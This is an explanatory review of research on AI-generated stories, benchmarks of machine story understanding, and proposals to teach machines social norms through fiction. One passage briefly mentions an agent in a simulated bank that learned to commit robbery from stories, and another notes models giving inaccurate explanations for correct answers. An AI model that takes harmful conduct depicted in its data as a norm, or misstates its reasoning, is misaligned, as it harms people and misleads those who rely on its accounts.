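Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, looked for similarities in AI-generated stories across cultures. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries (11,800 in total), asking for a "potential" Norwegian story, a "potential" Angolan story and so on. Most had the same plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or village, or returns there from the city, and finds that the community is losing touch with its past. She revives the place by organising a festival or something similar.

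The stories differed between countries mostly in setting. The American stories had small towns and trains, and 23 of the 50 titles began with "The Last Train". In the Norwegian stories, a young woman with a name like Freya or Astrid met a forest spirit who warned her that people and nature were out of balance, and 20 of the 50 were called "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers contrast the homecomings and festivals in the generated stories with the well-known Norwegian folktales about Askeladden, who leaves his family, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom.

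The stories contain almost no serious conflict. Soldiers appear in some of the Palestinian stories, but the characters respond with murals, tree planting and festivals. Words such as "refugee" and "kill" are rare or absent. The researchers suspect this is partly because developers filter violent text out of the training data and train models to avoid such subjects. They also note that the American plot closely resembles those of Hallmark television films.

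The study used only one small model and one prompt, varying just the nationality, and the researchers wonder how much the prompt caused the similarity. They closely read the stories for only four nationalities and sampled the rest. They also didn't collect human stories from the same countries, so the Norwegian comparison relies on folktales they already knew. The article appeared before peer review. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports a similar problem in Chinese, where popular models kept producing a plot in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

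*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by newer models with human ones. The human stories answered 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers were unlikely to have copied one another. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote stories from the same prompts. Judges then read one story and decided which of two others was closer to it in plot.

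People judged 100 of these sets. When the first story came from a model, they picked a different model's story over a human's 91.1% of the time. When the first story was by a human, they still picked a model's story over another human's 72.7% of the time, though on only 11 sets. An automatic method, which agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, gave a similar result on the full collection. D K and Hatzel conclude that the largest models write something like an average story, which resembles each human story fairly well, while the human stories differ from one another.

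Telling the models to make each story as different as possible from the previous ones barely helped. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, also did little, except in a model that had not gone through the final stages of training. In those stages, developers use people's preferences and other rewards to improve a model's answers. This suggests that training on reward, which can make stories better, may also make them more alike.

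### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, investigated where the sameness comes from. They gave four small current models five versions of the request "write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of them. These words include "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

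The models are not repeating what they read most often. "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels. Hamilton and Mimno could also search the training data of one of the four models, OLMo, because it is public. The name was rare in the ordinary web text. It was more common in the stories from the later stages of training, but still about 46 times rarer than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories from those later stages contained any of the eleven words, though the share rose from 3.0% in the first of these stages to 10.9% in the last. Many of the others were fan fiction or had adult content. The researchers speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, leaving harmless characters like the lighthouse keeper, but they did not test this.

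Scheherazade's stories were also predictable, but its graph reflected what most of its writers had mentioned. Hamilton and Mimno's result means that the frequency of an event in a language model's stories is a poor guide to its frequency in the stories people write, and a worse guide to its frequency in life.

A language model still has advantages over a plot graph. It can write about a dental visit without anyone collecting 60 stories about dentists, and it can combine that visit with a bank robbery, which Scheherazade could not do. It also writes its own sentences, in almost any style.

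A language model lacks a separate model of the situation that a person can read. Guzdial could find and remove a bad arrow in the movie-date graph, and the mistake would not appear in any later game. If a language model's characters pay for dinner twice, a person can correct that story or change the prompt, but there is no arrow to remove. Ye and colleagues' planner recovers some of this, because its causal links show why each event is in the plot. But they acknowledge that links may be missing, and correcting one plan does not affect the next.

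Mistakes are also harder to trace in language models. If Scheherazade learns an odd order of events, a researcher can find the few stories responsible and see whether the workers wrote something strange or the program grouped their sentences badly. Hamilton and Mimno had access to OLMo's training data, about four billion documents, and still could not say for certain why the model writes about lighthouses.

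## How well machines understand stories

Questions that test a machine's understanding of a story can cover the events, their order and causes, what the characters know and want, what the writer left unsaid, how a reader will feel, or what the story is meant to teach. A model can do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

A program can choose the right ending to a story without understanding the story. The Story Cloze Test, which Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced in 2016, gave a program four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert. Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. In the right ending they become good friends, and in the wrong one Karen hates her roommate. A year later, Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel trained a program that saw only the endings. It chose correctly about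 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The people who wrote the wrong endings had tended to make them more negative, so a word like "hated" helped the program spot them.

Other researchers later collected new endings without such clues, but the stories were still only four or five sentences long. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, consider tests of this kind unsuitable for current language models because stories this short lack much of what makes a narrative.

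### Questions about whole novels

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. The test, called NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

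One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns Nusis, a character in the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that she cannot work out which type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. According to the reader who wrote the pair, she fails because the object is a cure for a poison, not a key.

The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right, and no model with publicly available weights did better than chance. The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that depended on one or two sentences of the book, and 41.6% on those that required reasoning about the whole of it. They often gave inaccurate explanations for correct labels. Other readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with 148 of the labels (97.4%). That figure is not strictly comparable with the models' scores because it counts single claims, but the readers would have got about 95%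 of pairs right even if the four disagreements all fell in different pairs.

These models date from 2024. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 newer and older models on questions about complete novels, which averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. Most still struggled with the length, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Reading a novel also involves more than finding facts in it. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared human-written and model-written summaries of novels, and found systematic differences in style and in how the summaries related to the contents of the book.

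### Has the model read the book before?

If a novel or a study guide to it was in a model's training data, the model may answer questions about the novel from memory. Karpinska and colleagues therefore chose new books. Some earlier tests used well-known novels with the characters' names changed, but when the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from those altered novels, it identified both the originals and the changes.

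New books are a better control until models train on them. Newer models may have trained on books from 2023 and 2024, so Karpinska and colleagues plan to keep adding recent ones and have kept most of the claims private. Prior exposure is a bigger concern for *SagaScale* because it builds its questions with the help of sources such as Wikipedia pages, which models have probably read.

What a model remembers from training may matter less when the questions are about small details. *CLIPPER* (2025) used pairs of true and false claims about 479 public-domain books, including *Alice in Wonderland*, and reports that possible exposure to the texts in training did not affect the scores of the models it started from. A model may know the plot of *Alice* from summaries and still fail to spot a subtly altered claim. The paired format also helps against surface cues, because a model that labels every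 claim "true" scores zero.

### Finding plot holes

To notice that a story contradicts itself, a reader must keep track of what happened and what each event implies. Dr Watson's old war wound, for example, is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories. Ahuja and colleagues define such a continuity error formally. If F is the set of statements that are true in a story f, then one of those statements, φ, is an error when

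isTrue(f, F without φ) ⇒ isTrue(f, not φ)

which means that the rest of the story implies φ is false. In practice, readers also use what they know of the world, so a fuller version of the definition adds their background beliefs to F.

To make test stories, the researchers had GPT-4o pick a fact from the first act of an old tale. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the whole tale as if that fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts, so the combined story probably contradicted itself. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept 207 of about 300. They added an equal number of unaltered stories to form a set with an average length of 731 words, and made a second set with stories of up to 4,000 words.

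In the table, "detected" is the share of stories for which a reader correctly said whether there was an error. "Located" also requires pointing to the sentences that contradict each other.

| | Short stories: detected | Short stories: located | Longer stories: detected | Longer stories: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
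| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

The human figures come from nine English majors who judged 50 of the short stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them on detection but made different mistakes. People mostly overlooked details, while models treated a bluff or magic in a fairy tale as an inconsistency, or lost track of which characters were still alive. In one story, a character says he will not try any suit more than once and then tries several suits, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged as a contradiction.

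Letting models reason for longer rarely helped. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high made it produce more than five times as much reasoning, but its score for locating errors fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The models in this test are all from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

Because the researchers altered old tales, a model could not simply remember the plot holes. However, only the flawed stories contain passages rewritten by a language model, so a model could in principle detect the change of style instead of the contradiction. Requiring the model to locate the error reduces this problem, since it must also find the earlier sentence that conflicts with the altered one.

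Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check on its answers, to look for errors in stories written by models. It reported errors in 31% of the original fairy tales and in at least 45% of the summaries that models wrote of them. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon should still be asleep when he chases the prince. The absolute rates are not reliable, because the detector misjudged about a quarter of the short test stories, but the increase is large enough to suggest that the summaries have more errors than the originals.

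### What characters know and want

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and wishes "theory of mind". A standard test is a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The reader has to predict that Sally will look in the basket when she comes back, although the marble is no longer there.

By 2023 language models could solve many such stories, but small changes led them to wrong answers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) collects examples. In one, Sam sees a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can see the popcorn, but the model answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. In another, Mary picks up a can of Pringles without knowing that the chips inside are moldy. Models correctly answered that she did not know, but then often predicted that she would report the mold to the cashier.

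In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found that newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, coped better with altered stories. The published altered stories might have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. They think the newer models find the right answer more reliably but have not acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

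Harder tests use longer stories with more characters. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, asked whether models fail these tests because they misjudge people's minds or because they lose track of events. Their method resembles Riedl and Young's planner. A language model translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions. The researchers defined seven possible actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell), each with preconditions and effects. A separate program carries out the actions in order, ignores any whose preconditions are not met, and records who has seen which objects and heard which remarks. The language model is then given this record and answers the question.

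| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | With the record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (one person's actions around a house) | 69.4 | 90.9 | 82.5 |
| MuMa-ToM (actions and conversations of several people) | 58.6 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| FanToM (conversations that some people partly miss) | 40.5 | 79.3 | 87.5 |

On the household stories, Claude on its own correctly answered 93.3% of questions about beliefs but only 51.5% of those about goals. Adding the record raised its score on goals to 89.0%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these tests mainly for tracking events unreliably.

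GPT-4o still made errors of judgment. The researchers examined 40 questions that it got wrong even with the record, and in 27 of them the record was correct. In one, Karen opens the fridge and then the microwave, which has some chips in it, but she does not take them. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. The method also needs someone to write suitable actions beforehand, and seven would be too few for a novel.

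### What the writer leaves out, and what the reader feels

SAM and Scheherazade could infer events that a story skipped, such as a customer paying. Characters also leave things unsaid on purpose. A guest who remarks that the room is cold may want somebody to close the window. *OmniToM* (2026) had models list the characters' beliefs in several kinds of story. The models often did worse on stories with hints or non-literal remarks than on stories like Sally and Anne's, though the pattern varied between models.

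None of these tests covers how a reader will feel. Such a test would need an answer key based on readers' reactions, and those reactions may differ as much as the opinions of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's general readers did about good writing.

### Finding the moral

Riedl's argument for machine enculturation depends on machines being able to see the point of a story. In one of Aesop's fables, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who will remove it. A crane puts her beak into his mouth and pulls out the bone. When she asks for the reward, the wolf calls her ungrateful, since she got her head out unharmed. A machine that copied the wolf would learn to cheat anyone who helped it.

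*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the fable of the wolf and the crane and 708 others, most of them Western. A model has to choose each fable's moral from five options. For the wolf and the crane, the right one is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." The researchers designed the four wrong options to catch particular kinds of careless reading. One is the moral of another fable with similar characters. A second is a moral from another fable with character traits from the present one inserted. GPT-4o wrote the third from only the characters' traits, and the fourth from only the first tenth of the fable's sentences. One of the wrong options for the wolf and the crane is "Desperation can turn foes into allies", which suits the beginning of the story but not the end.

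The last column of the table shows a harder version, in which the researchers replaced the right moral with "None of the other options".

| Percentage of fables | Chose the right moral | Chose the moral based on the opening | Chose the moral based on traits | Right when the answer was "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 30.1 |
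| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 21.7 | 18.1 | 14.7 |

The larger models seldom chose morals from other fables. Their most common mistake was choosing a moral that fits only the beginning of the fable. This is a serious mistake for a machine learning from stories, because fables usually reward or punish their characters at the end. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, scored lower than the best models without that training.

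Except for GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, the models in the last column scored around or below the 20% that guessing would give. This may be partly because models tend not to reject every suggestion. The researchers also asked, for each moral separately, whether it was the moral of the fable. In 38% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly chose a moral over "none", it had rejected that same moral in the separate question. For GPT-4o the figure was 21%. On the separate questions, GPT-4o accepted about 92% of the correct morals, but nearly half of the morals it accepted were wrong.

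Some of those wrong answers may be defensible, because a fable can have more than one lesson. Human annotators found some fables ambiguous, and the researchers had to replace at least one option for 152 of them. They also updated morals that reflected outdated values. The test therefore measures whether a model finds a lesson that present-day readers would accept, which is not always the original one.

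Marcuzzo and colleagues also had people rate morals that models wrote in their own words, from 1 (unrelated to the story's message) to 5 (a perfect fit). GPT-4o averaged 3.83 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.76, but scores varied widely between fables.

The main objection to these results is that Aesop's fables are widely available, and the researchers think it highly likely that the models had seen them in training together with their morals. As one control, they replaced the characters with others, and GPT-4o's score dropped only from 84.0% to 82.2%. This small drop doesn't rule out memorisation, because GPT-4 Turbo could recognise novels with the names changed, and a fable with different characters may be just as easy to recognise.

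The researchers also added an empty sentence, such as "A fact is a fact", to the beginning and end of each fable, and included morals matching these sentences among the answer options. GPT-4o's score fell to 75.7%, and to 71.7% when they also changed the characters and inserted misleading traits. Marcuzzo and colleagues think the drop may be a sign of memorisation. The added sentences could equally have distracted the model, since a model reciting a remembered moral would have little reason to choose one about facts. Either explanation suggests that the model was not reading carefully. The researchers consider newly written fables a better control, though a more expensive one.

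### Whose moral?

*MORABLES* cannot show how models do on stories from other cultures. Wu and Piper (2026) came closer in *Lessons Without Borders?*. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated the summaries into 14 languages, producing 196 texts. For each text, three people from a matching region wrote a moral. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models also wrote morals, following instructions to answer as a native speaker from that country would.

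The researchers used software to score how similar the morals were in meaning. On average, GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals were closer to a person's than two people's morals were to each other. The models' morals also varied less between languages than people's did. For an Egyptian novel, GPT-4o wrote in both Arabic and Czech that seeking truth and freedom takes courage. An Italian reader wrote that the meaning of life comes from one's passions, and a Dutch reader wrote that the search for meaning is not linear.

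Wu and Piper also had the two large models label which of Schwartz's ten basic values each moral expressed. In both sets of labels, the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. With GPT-4o's labels, 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' expressed none of the ten values. With Gemini's labels, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the labeler.

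The differences between cultures were small even among people. Two morals written by people who shared a language were only slightly more similar than two written by people who did not (0.43 against 0.42), and the difference was not quite statistically significant. The models may therefore be smoothing out differences between individuals at least as much as differences between cultures.

It remains unclear whether models do worse on stories from less-represented cultures. One novel per country is too few to tell, and Wu and Piper warn against drawing general conclusions about cultures. Relying on machine translation also excludes languages that it handles poorly, which often have the least text for models to learn from. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) similarly found that when models wrote stories from proverbs in 15 languages, different models wrote similar stories even when the prompts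 came from different cultures.

Readers may not object to this. In a survey covering five of the novels, Wu and Piper showed people pairs of morals and asked which they preferred. Readers slightly favored the moral from their own culture when people had written both, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison.

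## What social norms a story carries, and what it leaves out

Wu and Piper's readers and models found the morals of novels, but machine enculturation requires more than that. A machine that has to behave well in a pharmacy also needs rules that writers seldom think to state, such as joining the back of the queue. Riedl assumes that stories contain such rules and that a reader can pick them up. The obvious way to check this is to study people, because he often compares his method to how children learn from stories.

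### Why stories might hold norms

Riedl writes that stories convey tacit knowledge and encode social values, citing the psychologist Jerome Bruner. Bruner argued in *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991) that people organise their experience and memory of human affairs mainly as narrative. If Bruner is right, much of what people know about how to behave takes the form of stories before anyone writes it down.

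Riedl also said, in an interview for Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, that writers "really cannot help but to instill" the values they cherish. He therefore treats characters' actions as demonstrations of appropriate behavior in hypothetical situations. A novelist may send a couple to a restaurant only so that they can quarrel, but the scene also shows how they speak to the waiter.

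The psychologists Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley have proposed a reason why invented stories might teach better than true ones. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) summarises their "simulation" model, in which a story works like a simplified model of social life. Readers can take a character's point of view from a safe distance, and the rules of social life are easier to see because the writer has left out so much else.

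*Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues, 2017) suggests why a whole group might need stories. People can fail to cooperate even when everyone would gain, because nobody knows what the others will do. A hunter has to know that he should share his catch, and also that the others know it. A tale told around the fire can teach both, since everyone hears the rule and sees who else is listening. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which norms depend on what people expect of one another. A machine that reads the same tale alone may learn the rule, but the people around it will not know that it has.

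### Children, a hidden toy and the cherry tree

Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, tested whether well-known tales make children more truthful. They tested 268 children aged 3 to 7, one at a time, in two Canadian cities. Each child sat facing away from a table and tried to identify a toy on it by its sound. After two easy toys, the experimenter said she had to fetch a storybook from her car. Before leaving, she put down a third toy, which played music that gave no clue to its identity, and told the child not to turn round. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children looked.

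When she came back, she read the child one of four stories. In "Pinocchio", the puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a wolf eats the shepherd boy and his sheep because nobody believes him any more. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises his honesty. "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying, served as the control. Then she asked whether it was OK to tell lies and whether the child had peeked.

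Only the Washington story made a significant difference, though the researchers had expected all three moral tales to work. About half of the peekers who heard it confessed, compared with around 30% in the control group, according to a summary in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Lee and colleagues write that these children were "more than three times less likely to lie", but that figure is an odds ratio, and they call the effect modest.

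In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 60 other children a changed ending, in which George lies and his father finds out, takes away his ax and says he is disappointed. These children did not confess significantly more often than the control group. The researchers conclude that praise for honesty probably matters more than punishment for lying.

However, the experiments compared instructions as well as stories. The experimenter asked children who had heard the Washington tale to be like George, and told the others not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy. The paper says the procedure for the changed ending was otherwise identical to the one for the original tale. Taken literally, this means she asked children to be like George after they had heard a version in which he lied.

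Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether the tale would work on its own. Sai and colleagues report that a later study found an effect only when an adult encouraged the children to be like the hero.

Sai and colleagues left out that encouragement and used Chinese tales. In their first study, all 108 children, aged 5 and 6, peeked, 36 for each story.

| Story | Children who confessed |
|---|---|
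| Zu Ti gets up early to practise with his sword (control) | 3 of 36 (8.3%) |
| Sima Guang lies to his father, who punishes him | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |
| Guo Moruo admits to picking flowers, and his uncle praises him | 13 of 36 (36.1%) |

In a second study, the experimenter told the flower story and then said that the truth would make her happy. Thirteen of 35 children confessed, which was no better than with the story alone.

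Other results are mixed. Sai and colleagues mention a Romanian study that found no effect and a study in Singapore that found one at ages 3 and 4 but not at 5 and 6. Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, report that 79.2% of Chinese schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 were honest after the Washington tale, compared with 42.6% of the control group. But they counted children who never peeked as honest, and in another comparison they put the control group at 28.1%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

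These children probably already knew that lying is wrong. The experiments suggest that the right story can prompt a child to act on a familiar norm a few minutes later. They don't test whether a story can teach a norm the child doesn't know, which is what Riedl wants stories to do for machines.

### Storytellers among the Agta

Three elders of the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, told Smith and colleagues four of the stories they normally tell. The characters are animals, a giant and heavenly bodies, rather than Agta people. In one story, a male sun and a female moon fight over who should light the sky. The moon proves as strong as the sun, so they agree that one will shine by day and the other by night. In another, a monkey leads his friends in trapping a giant. They congratulate him, then remind him that an eagle could still eat him. The researchers interpret the first story as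 being about equality between the sexes and the second as a warning to leaders not to put themselves above the group.

Riedl hopes to find norms that a listener has to work out, but it is not always clear what the norm is. In a third tale, a winged ant thinks she is too good for the other ants. She asks the bird, the wasp and other flying animals to be her friends, and they all tell her that she is an ant. When she goes home, the ants welcome her back and call her their queen. Smith and colleagues list social equality among the norms this story promotes, although a listener might conclude that having wings makes an ant a queen.

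The researchers also classified 89 stories from seven hunter-gatherer societies by subject. About 70% dealt mainly with social behavior.

To see whether storytelling goes with cooperation, researchers asked 297 people in 18 Agta camps to name their camp's best storytellers. They then had 290 adults play a game in which each player could keep a resource or give away any share of it. People gave more in camps where good storytellers were more common. A rise of one percentage point in nominations went with a rise of about 2.2 points in the share given away, after allowing for camp size and how closely members were related.

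The researchers also asked the Agta whom they would most like to live with. The odds of choosing a skilled storyteller were nearly twice as high as for other people. A reputation for fishing, the next most important skill, raised the odds by half. Skilled storytellers also had about half a child more than others, on average.

Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational". People who already get on well may tell more stories. The study measured who had a reputation for telling stories well, but did not record which stories people had heard or what they had learned from them. The researchers suggest an experiment in which some people hear a story about cooperation and then play a sharing game.

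### Does fiction teach people to read minds?

*Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013) reports five experiments in which adults who read literary fiction did better on tests of understanding others than adults who read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. In one of the tests, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people look at a photograph of an actor's eyes and pick the word that best describes what the actor is thinking or feeling.

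Replications have mostly gone against the claim that reading literary fiction improves theory of mind. In *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (2016), Panero and colleagues, working in three independent research groups, randomly assigned 792 people to the same kinds of reading as in the original study. Literary fiction gave no significant advantage on the eyes test. Kidd and Castano objected that the analysis included people who had not read the texts. Panero and colleagues replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind* that even Kidd and Castano's preferred analysis of the new data did not reproduce the original pattern. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading* adds that a project to repeat 21 social science studies also failed to reproduce the result.

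A replication by van Kuijk and colleagues, *The effect of reading a short passage of literary fiction* (2018), was largely consistent with Kidd and Castano's original study. Zwaan (2018), who worked on the replication, wrote on his blog that the effect appeared under a lenient rule for excluding participants and disappeared under a stricter one. He could think of no sound theoretical reason for this, since the reading had less chance to have an effect under the lenient rule. When the team combined its result with the original and the other published direct replications, the average effect was small and not statistically significant.

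The largest summary, by Wimmer and colleagues, pooled 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants and a wide range of outcomes. Reading fiction improved scores by 0.14 standard deviations on average, enough that a typical fiction reader would score higher than about 56% of the comparison group. Compared with reading nonfiction, the gain was 0.10. Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, found a larger effect of 0.27 on understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, but from only 12 studies.

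Wimmer and colleagues found significant gains from fiction in empathy and in understanding other minds. The gains in moral thinking and in judgments about other social groups, the outcomes closest to norms and values, were not significant. But the outcomes did not differ significantly from one another, so these results do not show that fiction helps empathy more than it helps moral thinking.

Most of these experiments used a single short text, whereas children hear stories for years. In an earlier experiment, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) had 104 people read a whole book over seven days, and the type of book made no difference to how their social and moral thinking developed. People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives tend to score higher, but that may be because people who are good at understanding others enjoy novels.

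### What people do and what they ought to do

In Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", the ministers and the crowd all praise clothes that do not exist, until a child says that the emperor has nothing on. A program that learned good conduct by counting what characters do would learn to praise the clothes too. The philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought to be* without explaining how. A program that treats common behavior as correct makes the same unexplained move.

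In *Designing a Moral Machine*, Keats compares Riedl's approach with that of the philosopher Susan Anderson and her husband Michael, a computer scientist. Ethicists give the Andersons' program examples of appropriate behavior, and the program derives a general principle from them. In 2010 the Andersons used this approach in a small robot that makes sure elderly people take their medication, which requires weighing a patient's health against the right to refuse. The program does not have to infer which conduct is right, because ethicists have already decided. According to Keats, Riedl thinks the world's literature contains far more about ethics than the works of philosophers alone, but this broader coverage does not solve Hume's problem.

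A better reply is that stories contain more than actions. Andersen tells readers that the ministers see nothing and fear looking stupid or unfit for office, so a reader who considers their thoughts will not mistake their praise for honest conduct. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Scheherazade, whose plot graphs keep only events and their order, than to a program that could follow the whole story. Common behavior is also decent evidence of norms in routine settings, since most people who pay for dinner think they should.

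### Villains, and heroes who steal

Writers often describe conduct they condemn. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", for example, the main character lies for most of the story. This does not worry Riedl, who told Science Friday that artificial intelligence is good at "picking out the most prevalent signals" and that anti-heroes are a "vast minority" of what a society has written.

This reply depends on good conduct outweighing bad in a large enough library of stories. That may work for queueing, since few writers bother to show people jumping the queue, but it is less convincing for murder, which is far more common in detective novels than in life. Bad conduct can also be the norm in a small collection about one situation. An agent in a simulated bank, for example, has learned to commit a robbery from stories about robberies.

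Readers also judge conduct by how things turn out, and the shepherd boy comes to a bad end. But in "Jack and the Beanstalk", Jack steals a giant's gold, hen and harp, causes the giant's death and lives happily ever after. Some retellers added a fairy who explains that the giant had robbed Jack's father first, evidently to justify what Jack does. Without the fairy, a learner that relied on endings would conclude that theft is rewarded.

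A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* proposed giving a machine stories in the order parents give them to children, starting with tales in which good and evil are easy to tell apart and keeping disturbing ones for later. The machine would move on to stories that break moral rules only once its "morality base" had proved solid. That seems sensible, though the commenter does not explain how to test a morality base. Somebody would also have to sort the stories first, which loses part of the appeal of giving a machine a whole culture's books.

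### What goes without saying

Goldilocks walks into someone else's house, eats the porridge, breaks a chair and falls asleep in a bed. In many versions, nobody says that people should not do this. Writers leave out norms that every listener knows, just as people describing a dinner out do not mention paying.

Riedl replies that storytellers usually pick a typical situation in which something unexpected happens, so that a reader can infer the norm from the exception. The bears in "Goldilocks" are upset that somebody has been eating their porridge, which implies that visitors should not eat it. He also points out that many children's books and television programs describe the ordinary course of things, such as a visit to the doctor or the first day of school.

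Inferring norms from the surprising events in a story is difficult because not every surprise breaks a norm. It is unusual for bears to own chairs, and unlucky for porridge to be too hot, but neither is wrong. If the learner pays attention to how characters react, the bears' complaints help it separate offenses from oddities. The method also works only for norms that a character breaks in some story. Few writers have a character stare at a stranger for two seconds too long, and paid workers would probably leave it out too, because people find such rules hard to put into words.

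### Whose norms?

In Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, the court spares the life of Shylock, a Jewish moneylender, on condition that he become a Christian, and the Christian characters regard this as mercy. A system that learned social norms by imitating the winning characters would also learn their prejudice against Jews.

Riedl's view, as Keats reports it, is that the sheer volume of literature should filter out individual biases. This is true of biases that really are individual. Suppose that what each writer conveys is roughly

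norm + shared prejudice + personal quirk

Averaging over thousands of writers shrinks the last term but not the second. Language models have learned from far more text than Riedl had in mind, but they still write stories full of national stereotypes.

Several experiments have found that particular stories reduce prejudice, for example against Arab Muslims. The philosophers Goffin and Friend argued in 2022 that these experiments do not rule out that other stories increase prejudice, and they gave reasons to think that harmful effects are more likely than good ones. Wimmer and colleagues, who include Friend, report this argument, but their own pooled results show no significant effect on judgments about other groups in either direction.

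Learning norms from stories can be defended on the grounds that norms are supposed to be local. A robot in a Manila restaurant needs local manners, and local stories are a reasonable place to look for them. Some tales also seem to work well outside their culture, as the cherry tree story did with Liang and colleagues' Chinese pupils. But a robot cannot learn from local stories alone which local customs are unjust, so its designers would need a second source for that. The ethicist Patrick Lin told Keats that it is too soon to settle on one technique.

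### Knowing a norm and caring about it

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. The shepherd knows that murder is forbidden. Glaucon suggests that anyone with such a ring would do the same, because people behave justly only when they cannot get away with injustice.

The children in Sai and colleagues' study had much less at stake, but 23 of the 36 who heard how Guo Moruo's uncle praised him still denied peeking. The researchers had excluded the few children who did not understand the story. Sai and colleagues think children may worry about getting into trouble if they admit to breaking a rule. The philosopher Gregory Currie, one of Wimmer's co-authors, has suggested that feeling for fictional characters may sometimes leave people with less empathy for others.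 He draws on research into "moral self-licensing", in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards.

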